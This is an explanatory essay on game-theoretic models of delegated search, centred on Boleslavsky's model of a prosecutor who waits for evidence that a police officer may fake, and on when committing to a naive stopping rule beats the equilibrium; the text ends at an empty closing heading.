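# Delegated Search with Conflicting Incentives: When Committing to a Naive Rule Beats the Equilibrium

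## Searching through someone else: the problem and the benchmarks

In delegated search, a decision maker relies on someone else for information, and the two want slightly different things. Economists call the party who bears the consequences of the decision the principal, and the party who runs or can influence the search the agent. Boleslavsky's *Waiting For Fake News* (2023) opens with the example of a prosecutor, the principal, who waits for evidence from the police.

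The police have investigated a suspect at length and found only circumstantial evidence. The prosecutor and the officer read that evidence the same way, and both want to see justice done. But the prosecutor's office is overloaded, and every trial takes time from other cases, a burden the officer does not share. On the present evidence, the prosecutor would drop the case, while the officer would charge the suspect.

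The prosecutor decides how long to keep the file open and whether to charge. The officer decides neither, but he can affect the evidence. If he thinks the suspect is probably guilty and expects the prosecutor to close the file soon, he has a motive to fabricate the missing direct evidence. Similarly, a venture capitalist waiting for a start-up's working prototype has to worry that the start-up will fake it. Boleslavsky's example is Theranos, the medical device company whose product turned out to be fake.

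Suppose the prosecutor, knowing all this, responds as well as she can at every moment, doubting evidence that looks too convenient and closing files early when she expects more of it. The officer foresees her doubts and fabricates evidence sooner, and the search loses some or all of its value to her. Boleslavsky shows that she can sometimes do better by committing in advance to act as if nobody could fabricate anything. Understanding when this commitment helps requires knowing what a good search looks like without interference.

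### When to stop looking

The one-person version of the problem dates from the Second World War. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a lecture that draws on Friedman's memoirs, recounts that the US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. The standard advice was to fix a number of paired firings beforehand, say 1,000, and declare a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. A Navy captain, Garret Schyler, objected that this was wasteful, since an experienced ordnance officer could often tell the answer after a few hundred rounds. Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not work out the right procedure and took the question to the statistician Abraham Wald.

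In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), Wald first published the method of deciding after each observation whether to take another. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he stated the general problem as minimizing the sum of the expected loss from a wrong decision and the expected cost of the observations, so one takes another observation only if doing so lowers that sum. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) treated the choice of whether to continue sampling for any number of actions.

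QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* illustrates the solution with an example in which there are two hypotheses, a wrong choice costs 25, and each observation costs 1.25. The decision maker starts from even odds, and her best policy is to keep observing while the probability of the first hypothesis is between 0.256 and 0.794, then decide. In 500 simulated runs, all with the second hypothesis true, she stopped after 2.82 observations on average and chose correctly 80% of the time. When observations cost twice as much, she stopped sooner and made more mistakes. Nobody deceived her and she followed the best policy, but she still made mistakes because greater certainty would have cost more than it was worth.

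In Wald's model, one person does the research, pays for it and makes the decision. Models of delegated search divide these jobs between two people. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) call their paper, *Research and the Approval Process*, a "strategic deconstruction" of Wald's model, and the phrase would fit most of the literature.

### Discounting and the hazard rate

In the prosecutor's case, observations are free and the drawback of searching is delay. To illustrate Boleslavsky's formulas with invented numbers, suppose that charging a guilty suspect is worth 1 to the prosecutor, charging an innocent one is worth 0, and dropping the case is worth 0.75 either way because it frees her office for other work. If she thinks the suspect is guilty with probability 0.6, charging now is worth 0.6 to her. Dropping the case is worth more, so it is her default action, which she takes if the search ends with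 no news.

Discounting means she values a payoff less the later it comes. At a rate of 5% a month, a payoff of 1 that is three months away is worth about 0.86 today. She could have 0.75 at once, so by delaying it she loses 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375 a month.

She must weigh that against the chance of decisive evidence. If the evidence shows innocence, she gains nothing, because she would have dropped the case anyway. If it shows guilt, she charges and gets 1 instead of 0.75. Her expected gain when the evidence arrives is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

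How much that is worth per month of waiting depends on how fast news comes. The hazard rate is the rate at which news arrives now, given that it has not arrived yet. Take 100 similar files, and suppose that evidence has turned up in 50 of them after one month, in 67 after two and in 75 after three. The hazard rate is then 1/(1 + t) per month after t months. It starts at 1 per month, or roughly a one-in-thirty chance on the first day, and it falls from there. A falling rate is natural if the prosecutor does not know whether decisive evidence exists at all, since every quiet month makes it likelier that there is none to find. (The silence does not change her view of the suspect's guilt, provided that evidence of guilt and evidence of innocence turn up equally fast, as they do in Boleslavsky's model.)

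| Months waited | Files still without evidence, of 100 | Hazard rate per month | Gain from waiting, per month | Cost of waiting, per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.0375 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.0375 |
| 2 | 33 | 0.33 | 0.050 | 0.0375 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.0375 |

She should stop after three months, when gain and cost are equal. In general, write θ for the value of dropping the case, μ for the probability of guilt and ρ for the discount rate. Waiting a little longer pays as long as the hazard rate is above

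ρθ / (μ(1 − θ)),

which is 0.25 here. Boleslavsky proves that when the hazard rate falls steadily, the searcher's payoff has a single peak, at the moment the rate reaches this level. If it starts below the level, she should not search at all.

The officer can do the same calculation with his own payoffs. Suppose dropping the case is worth only 0.5 to him. His default is then to charge, which is worth 0.6, and news helps him when it shows innocence and saves him from a mistake. He would stop at a hazard rate of 0.15, which is reached after five months and about three weeks. Left to himself, he would wait longer than she would and then charge, whereas she would drop the case. The longer wait depends on the disagreement being moderate. If dropping the case were worth less than 0.3 to him, he would want to stop before she did.

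### Which payoffs to compare

With no search, the prosecutor drops the case today and gets 0.75. That is the floor for any search worth having.

Under full information, she learns the truth at once, charges the guilty and drops the rest. Her expected payoff is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90. Nobody can offer her this, but it sets an upper bound on how much any information could be worth to her.

The first-best benchmark is the prosecutor's payoff when she controls both the search and the decision and all news is real. She still has to wait for the news, and in 25 files out of 100 it does not come within her three months. With the numbers above, the first best is about 0.81, which is 0.09 below the full-information benchmark. That gap exists because news takes time to arrive, and it would remain even if every officer were honest. Only a shortfall below 0.81 is harm caused by the agent's conflict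 of interest.

The officer also has a first best, based on his own payoffs. Henry and Ottaviani use a different benchmark, a planner who maximises the sum of both parties' payoffs, so a claim that an arrangement is "efficient" in one model may not hold in another.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each the best reply to the other, when neither player is bound by a promise. The prosecutor's equilibrium payoff is between 0.75 and 0.81. It cannot be below 0.75 because she can drop the case on the first day, and it cannot be above 0.81 because she cannot use fabricated evidence to beat the first best.

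Under commitment, the principal chooses a rule before the search starts, the agent knows the rule, and the principal keeps to it even when breaking it would benefit her. Her payoff depends on which rule she chooses. A prosecutor who committed to charging every suspect immediately would get 0.60, which is worse than not searching.

### Why a promise can help, and why she will want to break it

A game with two moves can show how commitment works. The payoffs come from Conitzer (2016), *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, and this report adds the police story. The officer first chooses a brief or a long investigation. The prosecutor then trusts or distrusts the file he sends her. Each cell lists her payoff first and his second.

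| | Brief investigation | Long investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prosecutor distrusts the file | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Prosecutor trusts the file | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The prosecutor gets one point more from distrusting the file than from trusting it, whatever the officer has done. She will therefore distrust it, and the officer knows this. A long investigation would earn him nothing, so in equilibrium he does a brief one and both get 1.

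If she instead commits, before he starts, to trusting whatever he sends, a long investigation gives him 1 and a brief one gives him 0. He therefore does the long one, and she gets 2. The commitment doubles her payoff, even though trusting him is a mistake in every column of the table.

Once she has the file from the long investigation, she could get 3 by breaking her promise and distrusting it. If the officer suspects that she will do this, he goes back to the brief investigation and she gets 1 again. A rule can be the right one to adopt beforehand and still be one that she wants to break later, because the benefit comes from what the officer does when he expects her to follow it, and he has already done it by the time she has to honour the rule. The prosecutor who waits for evidence faces the same temptation when a suspiciously convenient report arrives just before she means to close the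 file.

The power to commit cannot make her worse off, because she could commit to her equilibrium strategy and the officer's equilibrium reply would still be a best reply. In the small game, she would commit to distrust and get 1 as before. The argument needs care when the officer has several equally good replies, since he might pick a different one. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) analysed those cases for finite two-player games in which the leader may commit to a randomised strategy, and found that the leader's payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as in equilibrium.

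This guarantee depends on being free to choose among all rules, so it does not extend to a single rule picked because it is simple or sounds fair. Suppose the prosecutor commits to trusting one file in four, chosen at random. The officer then expects 0.75 from a brief investigation and 0.25 from a long one, so he still does the brief one. The prosecutor gets 1 when she distrusts the resulting file and 0 when she trusts it. Her average is 0.75, which is less than she would have got without committing.

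She can also do better than outright trust. If she trusts 51 files in 100, a long investigation is still slightly better for the officer than a brief one, and she gets 2.49. She can approach 2.5 by moving closer to one half, but at exactly one half he is indifferent, and if he then chooses the brief investigation she gets 0.5. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that in almost all games where the leader's best commitment involves randomising, a follower who strays only slightly from his best reply can seriously hurt her. She can move away from the point where he is indifferent and still get nearly the full amount, but the closer she stays to it, the more she depends on his being exact. Outright trust gives her half a point less than the ideal, but the officer then loses a whole point if he slips, so he probably won't. That seems to me a fair argument for plain rules.

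According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), if a two-player game has no coincidental ties and the leader's best commitment involves no randomising, then that commitment and the follower's reply form an equilibrium, so the leader is not tempted to break it. The theorem covers finite games and does not apply directly to a search in continuous time. Still, it gives some reason to suspect that a non-random commitment the principal wants to break is not the best one she could have made, even where it beats the equilibrium.

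### Who stops, who sees the news, and what can be false

The models of delegated search differ mainly in how they divide up the prosecutor's problem. In Boleslavsky's main model, the principal decides when to stop, both parties see news arrive, and the agent may be able to fabricate a favourable report that looks exactly like a real one. If the principal hands her authority to the agent, he has nobody left to deceive, but an intermediary who takes over her decision still faces the risk of fabricated news. In Henry and Ottaviani's model of drug approval, a company pays for the research and chooses when to give up, a regulator chooses when to approve, and the results are public and cannot be falsified. In models where the agent learns in private, the principal cannot check what he has learned, and he can misreport it. In models where the agent looks through many candidates and proposes one,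 he decides when to stop looking and the principal sees only his proposal, so he can hide a candidate from her but cannot invent one.

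## Waiting for news that may be faked

Boleslavsky's model has two players, one decision and at most one piece of news. The principal chooses between a safe action, whose value she knows, and a risky action, whose value she does not. For the prosecutor, dropping the case is safe and charging the suspect is risky. The principal may choose at any moment, and her choice is final and ends the game.

Charging the suspect is the risky action, and it pays both players 1 if he is guilty and 0 if he is innocent. Their interests conflict only because the safe action, dropping the case, pays θ to the principal and a smaller amount, β, to the agent. Both amounts are between 0 and 1, so if the players knew the truth, they would agree to charge a guilty suspect and drop the case against an innocent one. But they know only that the suspect is guilty with probability μ, which lies between β and θ. On the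 present evidence, the principal's expected payoff is higher if she drops the case, and the agent's is higher if she charges the suspect. Both players discount the future at rate ρ.

Real news reveals the truth. It arrives at a random time, and its hazard rate H(t) falls over time. The agent is manipulative with probability σ and normal otherwise, and only he knows which. A manipulative agent can fake a favourable report (evidence of guilt) at any instant and at no cost, and the fake looks exactly like a real report. A normal agent can only wait for real news. Neither type knows more about the suspect than the principal does.

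Some of these restrictions matter less than they seem to. A manipulative agent who could also fake or hide evidence of innocence would not want to. He prefers a charge unless real evidence of innocence has turned up, in which case he wants the case dropped as quickly as the principal does. A small cost of faking would change the principal's strategy but not the agent's. But secrecy is essential. Boleslavsky notes that if the principal could see the manipulation, the agent would not manipulate at all in equilibrium. He also would not openly end the search if he had the power to, since she would respond by dropping the case.

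Only one report can arrive, so the principal has no reason to wait once she has it. A report of innocence must be real, so she drops the case. Her difficulty is deciding what to do with a report of guilt and how long to wait for one.

### What silence tells her

Suppose two months pass with no report. In the model, this doesn't make the suspect any more likely to be innocent. Real evidence of guilt and real evidence of innocence arrive at the same speed, so the absence of real news is equally likely either way. The agent does not know whether the suspect is guilty, so when he plans to fake evidence cannot depend on guilt either. The principal sees a report when real evidence arrives or when the agent fakes it, whichever comes first, so the timing of the report is also unrelated to guilt.

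In symbols, let G(t) be the probability that real news has arrived by time t, and F_A(t) the probability that a manipulative agent plans to fake by then. The probability of no report by time t is

(1 − G(t)) × (1 − σF_A(t)),

whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. The principal's belief therefore stays at μ until a report arrives, and her default action stays the same.

Silence does change two of her other beliefs. She becomes less hopeful that real news is coming, which is why H(t) falls. And once a manipulative agent might already have faked something, continued silence makes her think the agent is more likely to be normal.

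The assumption that evidence of guilt and evidence of innocence surface equally fast is a strong one. If evidence of guilt usually surfaced faster, the suspect would seem more likely to be innocent the longer no evidence appeared, and the agent might come to agree that she should drop the case. Equal speeds keep their disagreement constant, so any change in their behaviour over time comes from the search itself.

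### How long each would wait alone

In the first best, as in the earlier example, waiting costs the principal ρθ per unit of time and gains her μ(1 − θ)H(t), so she should stop when H(t) has fallen to

ρθ / (μ(1 − θ)).

The agent's default is to charge, which is worth μ to him, so delay costs him ρμ. News helps him when it shows innocence, which happens with probability 1 − μ, because he then gets β instead of the 0 that a mistaken charge would have brought. His gain is β(1 − μ)H(t), and he should stop when H(t) has fallen to

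ρμ / (β(1 − μ)).

Boleslavsky assumes that the hazard rate starts above the principal's cutoff and eventually falls below it, so she wants to search for some time but not forever. Boleslavsky also assumes that the agent's cutoff is lower than hers, so the agent wants to search longer. The agent's cutoff is lower when β > μ²(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − μ)), that is, when the principal and agent do not disagree too much about the safe action.

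The second assumption greatly simplifies the problem, because an agent who wants a longer search has only one reason to fake, which is to stop the principal from dropping the case. An agent who wanted a shorter search would also fake to end it. Boleslavsky leaves that more complicated case for future study, so the results do not cover an officer who is simply in a hurry.

Suppose, for example, that the suspect is guilty with probability 0.5, and that dropping the case is worth 0.6 to the prosecutor and 0.45 to the officer. The discount rate is 0.1 per month. Decisive evidence exists with probability 0.8, and if it exists, it arrives at a rate of 1 per month. Boleslavsky mentions this kind of news process as one that fits the model. The numbers are invented, and the figures calculated from them below are not from the paper.

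The hazard rate is then 4/(4 + eᵗ) per month. It starts at 0.80 and falls to 0.60 after one month and 0.35 after two. The prosecutor's cutoff is 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30, which the hazard rate reaches after 2.23 months. The officer's cutoff is 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.45 × 0.5) = 0.22, which it reaches after 2.64 months. β is above 0.33, as the second assumption requires. The prosecutor's first best is worth 0.669, compared with 0.600 if she drops the case on the first day.

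### Why she cannot simply trust the news

Suppose the prosecutor carries out a naive search, ignoring the possibility of fakes. She waits 2.23 months, charges if a report of guilt arrives, and otherwise drops the case.

For most of that time, a manipulative officer has no reason to interfere. He can still get his charge if he waits until next week to fake a report, and in the meantime real evidence might save him from charging an innocent man. As long as she keeps waiting, he is in the same position as if he controlled the search himself, and he would like it to last 2.64 months.

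His position changes at 2.23 months, when she is about to drop the case, so he fakes a report just before she does. The officer acts early to forestall the move he expects from her, a motive Boleslavsky calls preemption. Even a perfectly patient agent would have this motive.

This makes reports on the last day nearly worthless. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the officer is manipulative. The chance that real evidence of guilt arrives that day is about 0.5%, while the chance of a fake is 30%. A report of guilt would raise the prosecutor's belief from 50% to only about 51%, and she needs more than 60% to charge, so she would ignore it. The officer would expect this and fake a little sooner.

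This reasoning does not extend all the way back to the first day. Boleslavsky explains why using two short, adjacent periods just before the planned end of the search, an early one and a late one. In each period, any report arrives before the prosecutor decides whether to stop.

Suppose she plans to stop at the end of the late period. A manipulative officer then fakes a report in that period. She recognises that a report in such a short period is probably fake, so she would drop the case whether or not she receives one. She therefore gains nothing by waiting through the late period and does better to stop at the end of the early one.

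But if he expects her to stop early, he fakes early. If no report arrives in the early period, the officer must be normal, because a manipulative one would have sent a report by then. Any later report is therefore real, so she wants to keep waiting and again prefers to stop late.

He wants to fake in the period in which she stops, and she wants to stop in the period in which he doesn't fake. No pair of definite plans can satisfy both, so each has to be unpredictable, as in matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. In continuous time, the faking and stopping that a naive search would concentrate at a single moment spread backwards over an interval. Boleslavsky calls this a "stochastic unraveling" of the first best.

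### Two deadlines

Boleslavsky's Proposition 1 describes any equilibrium in which the principal gains from searching. Before a soft deadline, S, the agent doesn't fake news and the principal doesn't stop waiting. Between S and a hard deadline, T, a manipulative agent fakes news at a random time, and the principal stops waiting at a random time. She acts on every report, including those that might be fake. If she is still waiting at T, she stops for certain.

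The hard deadline is when the principal would have stopped in her first best, which is 2.23 months in the example. It could not be earlier, because if all the faking were over before then, a principal who had heard nothing would know that the agent was normal and would want to continue until 2.23 months, as if nobody could fake. After 2.23 months, even real news comes too slowly to be worth the wait, so the deadline could not be later either.

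The soft deadline has to come after the first day. If she were willing to stop at once, her payoff could be no better than if she didn't search, so the search would not be beneficial.

How often each player acts between the deadlines follows from keeping the other indifferent. Take the principal first. While she waits, she gains μ(1 − θ)H(t) from the chance of real news and loses ρθ to delay, as before. She now also risks a fake, which leads her to charge when she would have done better to drop the case, and costs her θ − μ on average. If fakes arrive at rate f(t), she is indifferent between waiting and stopping when

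f(t) = (μ(1 − θ)H(t) − ρθ) / (θ − μ).

This is the rate from her point of view, averaged over the chance that the agent is normal and never fakes at all.

The agent compares faking now with faking a little later. Waiting brings him β(1 − μ)H(t) from the chance of real news and costs him ρμ in delay. He also risks that the principal will drop the case before he acts, which costs him μ − β. He is indifferent when she stops at the rate

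q(t) = (β(1 − μ)H(t) − ρμ) / (μ − β).

Each player's behaviour therefore depends on the other's payoffs. The formula for faking omits the agent's β, and the formula for the principal's stopping rate omits her θ, although θ does determine when the hard deadline falls.

Proposition 2 turns these rates into the two mixing distributions. The probability that a manipulative agent has faked by time t is

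F_A(t) = (1/σ) × [1 − exp(−∫ f(s) ds)],

and the probability that the principal has chosen to stop by time t, for t before the hard deadline, is

F_P(t) = 1 − exp(−∫ q(s) ds).

Both integrals run from S to t. At T, her probability of having stopped jumps to 1. The soft deadline is the only starting time at which a manipulative agent has just finished faking when T arrives, which means that

1 − exp(−∫ f(s) ds) = σ,

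with the integral running from S to T. If manipulation is more likely, there is more faking to fit in before the hard deadline, so it has to begin sooner.

In the example, f(t) = 2H(t) − 0.6 and q(t) = 4.5H(t) − 1. With σ = 0.3, the soft deadline comes at 1.00 month. The table tracks a file on which no report has arrived yet.

| Months | Rate of real news | Rate of fakes, as she sees it | Chance that the officer is manipulative | Chance that she has not yet stopped | Her belief in guilt if a favourable report arrives |
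| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just before 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Just after 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| 1.50 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 12% | 50% | 70% |
| 2.00 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1% | 32% | 82% |
| Just before 2.23 | 0.30 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 29% | almost 100% |

The prosecutor plans to wait until the hard deadline T with probability 0.29. A manipulative officer could not concentrate fakes at a single moment in this way, because a report at that moment would then be worthless and the prosecutor would ignore it. The probability she places on T does no harm, because a manipulative officer always fakes before T.

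In those 29% of cases, she does exactly what a naive searcher would do, waiting the full 2.23 months and acting on anything she receives. Boleslavsky remarks that an outside observer might think she had no idea that evidence could be fake. Her strategy takes full account of that possibility, but an observer could not tell this from a single file.

### What the equilibrium is worth

Between the two deadlines, the prosecutor is indifferent about when to stop, so her expected payoff equals what she would get by always stopping at the soft deadline, S. Nobody has faked anything before then, so this is the payoff of a first-best search that ends too soon. Likewise, a manipulative officer's expected payoff equals what he would get by always faking at S. Continuing past S, even with the chance of finding real evidence, therefore doesn't raise the expected payoff of either.

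In the example, her payoff is 0.656. The threat of fakes lowers the value of searching to her from 0.069 in the first best to 0.056, a loss of a little under a fifth. It is as if she closed the file after one month instead of 2.23.

The officer does not necessarily gain from being able to fake evidence. If the prosecutor knew that he was normal, she would search for the full 2.23 months and then drop the case, and his payoff would be 0.585. If she thinks he is manipulative with probability 0.3, a manipulative officer gets only 0.575. He would do better if he could prove that he was unable to fabricate evidence, but he cannot prove this because it is false.

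| Probability that the officer is manipulative | Soft deadline, in months | Prosecutor's payoff | Manipulative officer's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 2.23 | 0.669 | 0.596 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 0.666 | 0.590 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.656 | 0.575 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.638 | 0.550 |
| Above 0.69 | None | 0.600 | 0.450 if she stops at once |

Being able to fake news helps him when she hardly suspects him. The benefit shrinks as her suspicion grows, because she becomes more willing to stop early. Once her suspicion passes a level somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, the ability leaves him worse off.

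A little suspicion barely hurts the prosecutor. At a probability of 0.1, the soft deadline comes about three weeks earlier, yet she loses only 0.003. The weeks she loses first are the last ones of the optimal search, which are worth very little because she stops when waiting no longer benefits her. The losses grow as the soft deadline moves into the early period, when real evidence arrives quickly.

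### When to believe a favourable report

The last column of the earlier table shows a pattern that Boleslavsky calls "collapse and recovery". A report of guilt is conclusive for the first month. Its credibility drops suddenly to 67% at the soft deadline, then rises back towards certainty.

The 67% is easy to reconstruct. Just after the soft deadline, real evidence of guilt arrives at a rate of about 0.30 per month (half of all real news) and fakes arrive at a rate of about 0.59. Roughly one report in three is real, and it proves guilt. The other two are fake and say nothing about the suspect, who is then guilty with probability 0.5. One third of 100% plus two thirds of 50% is 67%. In general, her belief after a favourable report between the two deadlines is

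θ + (θ − μ)ρθ / (μ(1 − μ)H(t) − ρθ),

which rises as H(t) falls.

Her belief after a report never falls as low as θ, which is 60% here. If a report only brought her to 60%, she would be indifferent between charging and dropping the case, and would have gained nothing by waiting for it. She will wait only if a report would be convincing enough to make up for the delay, so in equilibrium she can follow every report even though she knows that some are fake.

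The recovery is harder to understand, because a manipulative officer who has not yet faked becomes more desperate as the hard deadline approaches. In the example, his own rate of faking rises from about 2 per month at the soft deadline to 3 at 1.50 months and nearly 9 at 2.00 months, and it goes to infinity at the hard deadline. But the longer the prosecutor hears nothing, the less likely it is that she is dealing with such an officer. By 2.00 months that chance has fallen from 30% to about 1%. It falls faster than his rate of faking rises, so the overall risk of a fake declines to zero.

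The two effects reinforce each other. Her growing trust allows a remaining manipulative officer to fake so aggressively that another quiet day is good evidence that the officer is normal.

So she should trust a report that arrives close to the hard deadline more than one that arrives weeks earlier. In a naive search she should conclude the opposite, because the fakes all come at the end. She can use a report's date to judge how far to trust it only if she knows what the officer expected her to do.

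A related model gives a different pattern. In *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, Ekmekci, Gorno, Maestri and colleagues (2020) study an agent who knows his own prospects and secretly inflates a continuous measure of performance to persuade the principal to keep waiting. Boleslavsky summarises their finding as a spike in measured performance just before the principal stops. In their model the agent has private information and news arrives gradually, whereas the officer knows no more about the suspect than the prosecutor does, and a single report settles the matter.

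The doubtful phase can also come first. In Boleslavsky and Taylor (2024), *Make it 'til you fake it*, an agent may submit a fake project instead of a real one. He fakes at random in an initial phase, the principal approves at random, and only submissions that arrive after this phase benefit her. Boleslavsky notes two other differences between the models: in *Make it 'til you fake it*, the agent cheats because he is impatient for his reward, and the principal has no outside option, so she never has to decide when to stop waiting.

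### When the search is worthless

As the probability of manipulation rises, the soft deadline moves towards the first day. It gets there when σ reaches the threshold

σ̄ = 1 − exp(−∫ f(s) ds),

where the integral runs from 0 to T. In the example the threshold is 0.69. Below it, Proposition 2 gives the only equilibrium of the game. At or above it, Proposition 3 says, there are many equilibria, and in every one of them the principal's payoff is θ, the same as if she had never searched.

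In one of these equilibria she drops the case immediately. The officer never gets the chance to fake anything, and what keeps her from waiting is her expectation of what he would do if she did. He plans to fake at the rate f(t) from the first day, which is just enough to cancel the value of any real news. (As printed in the proposition, his distribution continues past the hard deadline, where the formula would make a cumulative probability fall, which is impossible. The result survives if he follows the formula up to T and, with whatever probability is left over, fakes later or not at all, because she never gains by waiting beyond T.)

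Boleslavsky finds it striking that search can lose all its value "even if the degree of preference misalignment between principal and agent is arbitrarily small". This is correct, but the result depends on how likely manipulation is. If θ and β are very close, μ lies between them, so the principal is nearly indifferent between charging and dropping the case. A fake then does her little harm, and it takes many fakes to cancel the value of waiting.

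The threshold in the example is very sensitive to the prosecutor's payoff from dropping the case. If that payoff is 0.65 instead of 0.60, search is worthless once the probability of manipulation exceeds 0.40. At 0.55, the threshold is 0.96. At 0.51, with the officer's payoff raised to 0.49 so that he still wants the longer search, the threshold is within a few billionths of 1, so a nearly aligned officer can make search worthless only if the prosecutor is practically certain that he can fake.

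Raising θ also brings both deadlines forward. A prosecutor with a busier office gains more by dropping the case, so she would stop sooner even if all the evidence were real, and a manipulative officer has to start faking sooner to keep ahead of her. He hurries in every case because he expects that she will close the file and that a last-minute report would not change her mind. If she made a binding promise to act on such a report, he would have no reason to hurry.

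## Committing to naive search

Boleslavsky considers such a promise. Before the search starts, the principal commits to waiting until the hard deadline, T, and acting on all news that arrives up to and including T. This is her first-best strategy, applied unchanged even though reports can now be fake. She adopts the rule knowing how likely a fake is, so she is not naive herself.

The promise must cover reports that arrive exactly at T. In the main model, Boleslavsky assumes that a principal who planned to stop at a given moment drops the case even if a favourable report arrives at that moment. That convention would make the promise unworkable, because the officer would want to fake a report at the last moment before T, and in continuous time there is no such moment. Accepting reports at T gives him a definite last chance. In an office, this would mean closing the file only after opening the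 last day's post.

The prosecutor can calculate T from her own payoffs, the probability of guilt and the rate at which real news arrives. Unlike her equilibrium strategy, T doesn't depend on how likely the officer is to be manipulative or on what dropping the case is worth to him.

### How the agent replies

A manipulative officer who faces a naive search prefers to wait until it is about to end before faking a report. In the running example, the chance of real news is still worth 0.0675 a month to him at T, more than the 0.05 he loses by waiting. He can wait until T because the prosecutor has promised to act on a report even then, whereas without that promise her distrust of late reports would lead him to fake one sooner.

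Every report before T is therefore real, and the prosecutor can rely on it. She knows that a report of guilt at T is almost certainly fake. She still thinks the suspect is guilty with probability 0.5, so charging is worth 0.5 to her and dropping the case is worth 0.6, but she must charge because she promised to.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the officer is manipulative. The table shows how 1,000 files would turn out on average, with and without the promise.

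| | Real evidence arrives | Officer fakes a report | Prosecutor stops with no report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium | 607 | 81 | 312 |
| Naive search | 714 | 86 | 200 |

The promise slightly increases faking, because the prosecutor no longer closes files before the officer gets round to faking a report. About half the faked reports concern innocent suspects, so she charges about 43 innocent people instead of 41. In return, she gets real evidence in 107 more files.

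### What the promise costs

To calculate the prosecutor's payoff, we can split the files into those where real news arrives by T and those where it doesn't. Real news is worth μ + (1 − μ)θ to her on average, since she charges the guilty and drops the rest. If none arrives, she drops the case when the officer is normal and charges when he is manipulative. With g(s) for the probability density of real news arriving at time s, her payoff is

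∫ exp(−ρs) g(s) (μ + (1 − μ)θ) ds + exp(−ρT) (1 − G(T)) ((1 − σ)θ + σμ),

where the integral runs from 0 to T. In the first best, the last bracket would simply be θ. Everything else is the same, so naive search gives her

first-best payoff − exp(−ρT) × (1 − G(T)) × σ × (θ − μ).

The four factors in the loss are easy to interpret:

- exp(−ρT) is the discount for the harm being T months away. In the example it is 0.80.
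- 1 − G(T) is the chance that no real news has arrived by then, which is 0.286. If real evidence nearly always turned up in time, the promise would cost almost nothing.
- σ is the chance that the officer is manipulative.
- θ − μ is what she loses by charging on no evidence, and it is 0.1. The loss is this small because half the suspects are guilty. She gains 0.4 by charging a guilty suspect whose case she would have dropped, and loses 0.6 by charging an innocent one.

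Multiplying them gives a loss of about 0.023σ. The officer's own payoff, β, doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only because he must want a longer search than she does; otherwise he would not wait until T.

### Why the promise beats the equilibrium

A principal who can commit to any rule does at least as well as in equilibrium, but that does not guarantee the same for a particular rule such as naive search. Even a principal who can choose any rule may gain nothing from commitment, as *The (No) Value of Commitment* (2025) shows in an example with evidence and an unobserved action by the agent. The case for naive search therefore needs its own proof, which Boleslavsky gives in Proposition 4.

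The proof compares how fast the two payoffs fall as σ rises. Let D(t) = exp(−ρt)(1 − G(t)), the value today of receiving 1 at time t if no real news has come by then. D(t) falls over time because of discounting and because real news becomes more likely to have arrived.

With naive search, the payoff falls in a straight line as σ rises. Its slope is −(θ − μ)D(T).

The equilibrium payoff is what a first-best search would give if it ended at the soft deadline, S. As σ rises, S moves earlier. Moving S earlier by a small amount of time costs the principal, per unit of time,

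D(S) × (μ(1 − θ)H(S) − ρθ),

which is the net value of searching at that moment. From the equation that determines S in Proposition 2, the speed at which S moves earlier as σ rises is

(θ − μ) / ((1 − σ)(μ(1 − θ)H(S) − ρθ)).

When we multiply the two, the net value of searching cancels. The equilibrium payoff therefore has a slope of

−(θ − μ)D(S) / (1 − σ).

The cancellation occurs because the principal loses more days when each day is worth less. Close to the hard deadline, an extra day of search is worth very little, so even a modest rate of fakes offsets its value. At that rate, fitting in all the faking takes many days, so S has to move a long way and the principal loses many days that are each worth almost nothing. Further from the deadline, she loses fewer days, but each is worth more.

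Subtracting one slope from the other shows how fast the gap between naive search and the equilibrium grows:

(θ − μ) × (D(S)/(1 − σ) − D(T)).

This gap is positive for any σ above zero, because S comes before T, which makes D(S) larger than D(T), and dividing by 1 − σ makes it larger still. At σ = 0 both payoffs equal the first best, so the gap is zero. It then rises with σ up to the threshold σ̄, where equilibrium search becomes worthless. Naive search therefore gives a higher payoff than equilibrium search for every σ above zero at which equilibrium search has any value.

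Above σ̄ the equilibrium payoff stays at θ while the payoff from naive search keeps falling at the same rate, so the gap shrinks in a straight line. (The printed proof has a slip here. It says that the gap at σ̄ is greater than θ, where it should say greater than zero.)

A shorter argument, which is not in the paper, gives the same result below σ̄. In equilibrium the prosecutor is indifferent between all stopping times from S to T, so her payoff equals what she would get by always waiting until T and acting on every report, which is a naive search. Under the promise, the only difference is that the officer fakes at T instead of at a random time between S and T.

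An earlier fake is worse for her because it happens in more files, since real news has had less time to arrive, and because it ends a search that was still worth something. In the example with σ = 0.3, a manipulative officer who plans to fake at the soft deadline lowers her expected payoff, measured from the first day, by 0.057, compared with 0.023 if he plans to fake at T. The promise moves all the faking to T, where it does the least harm.

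### How much she gains

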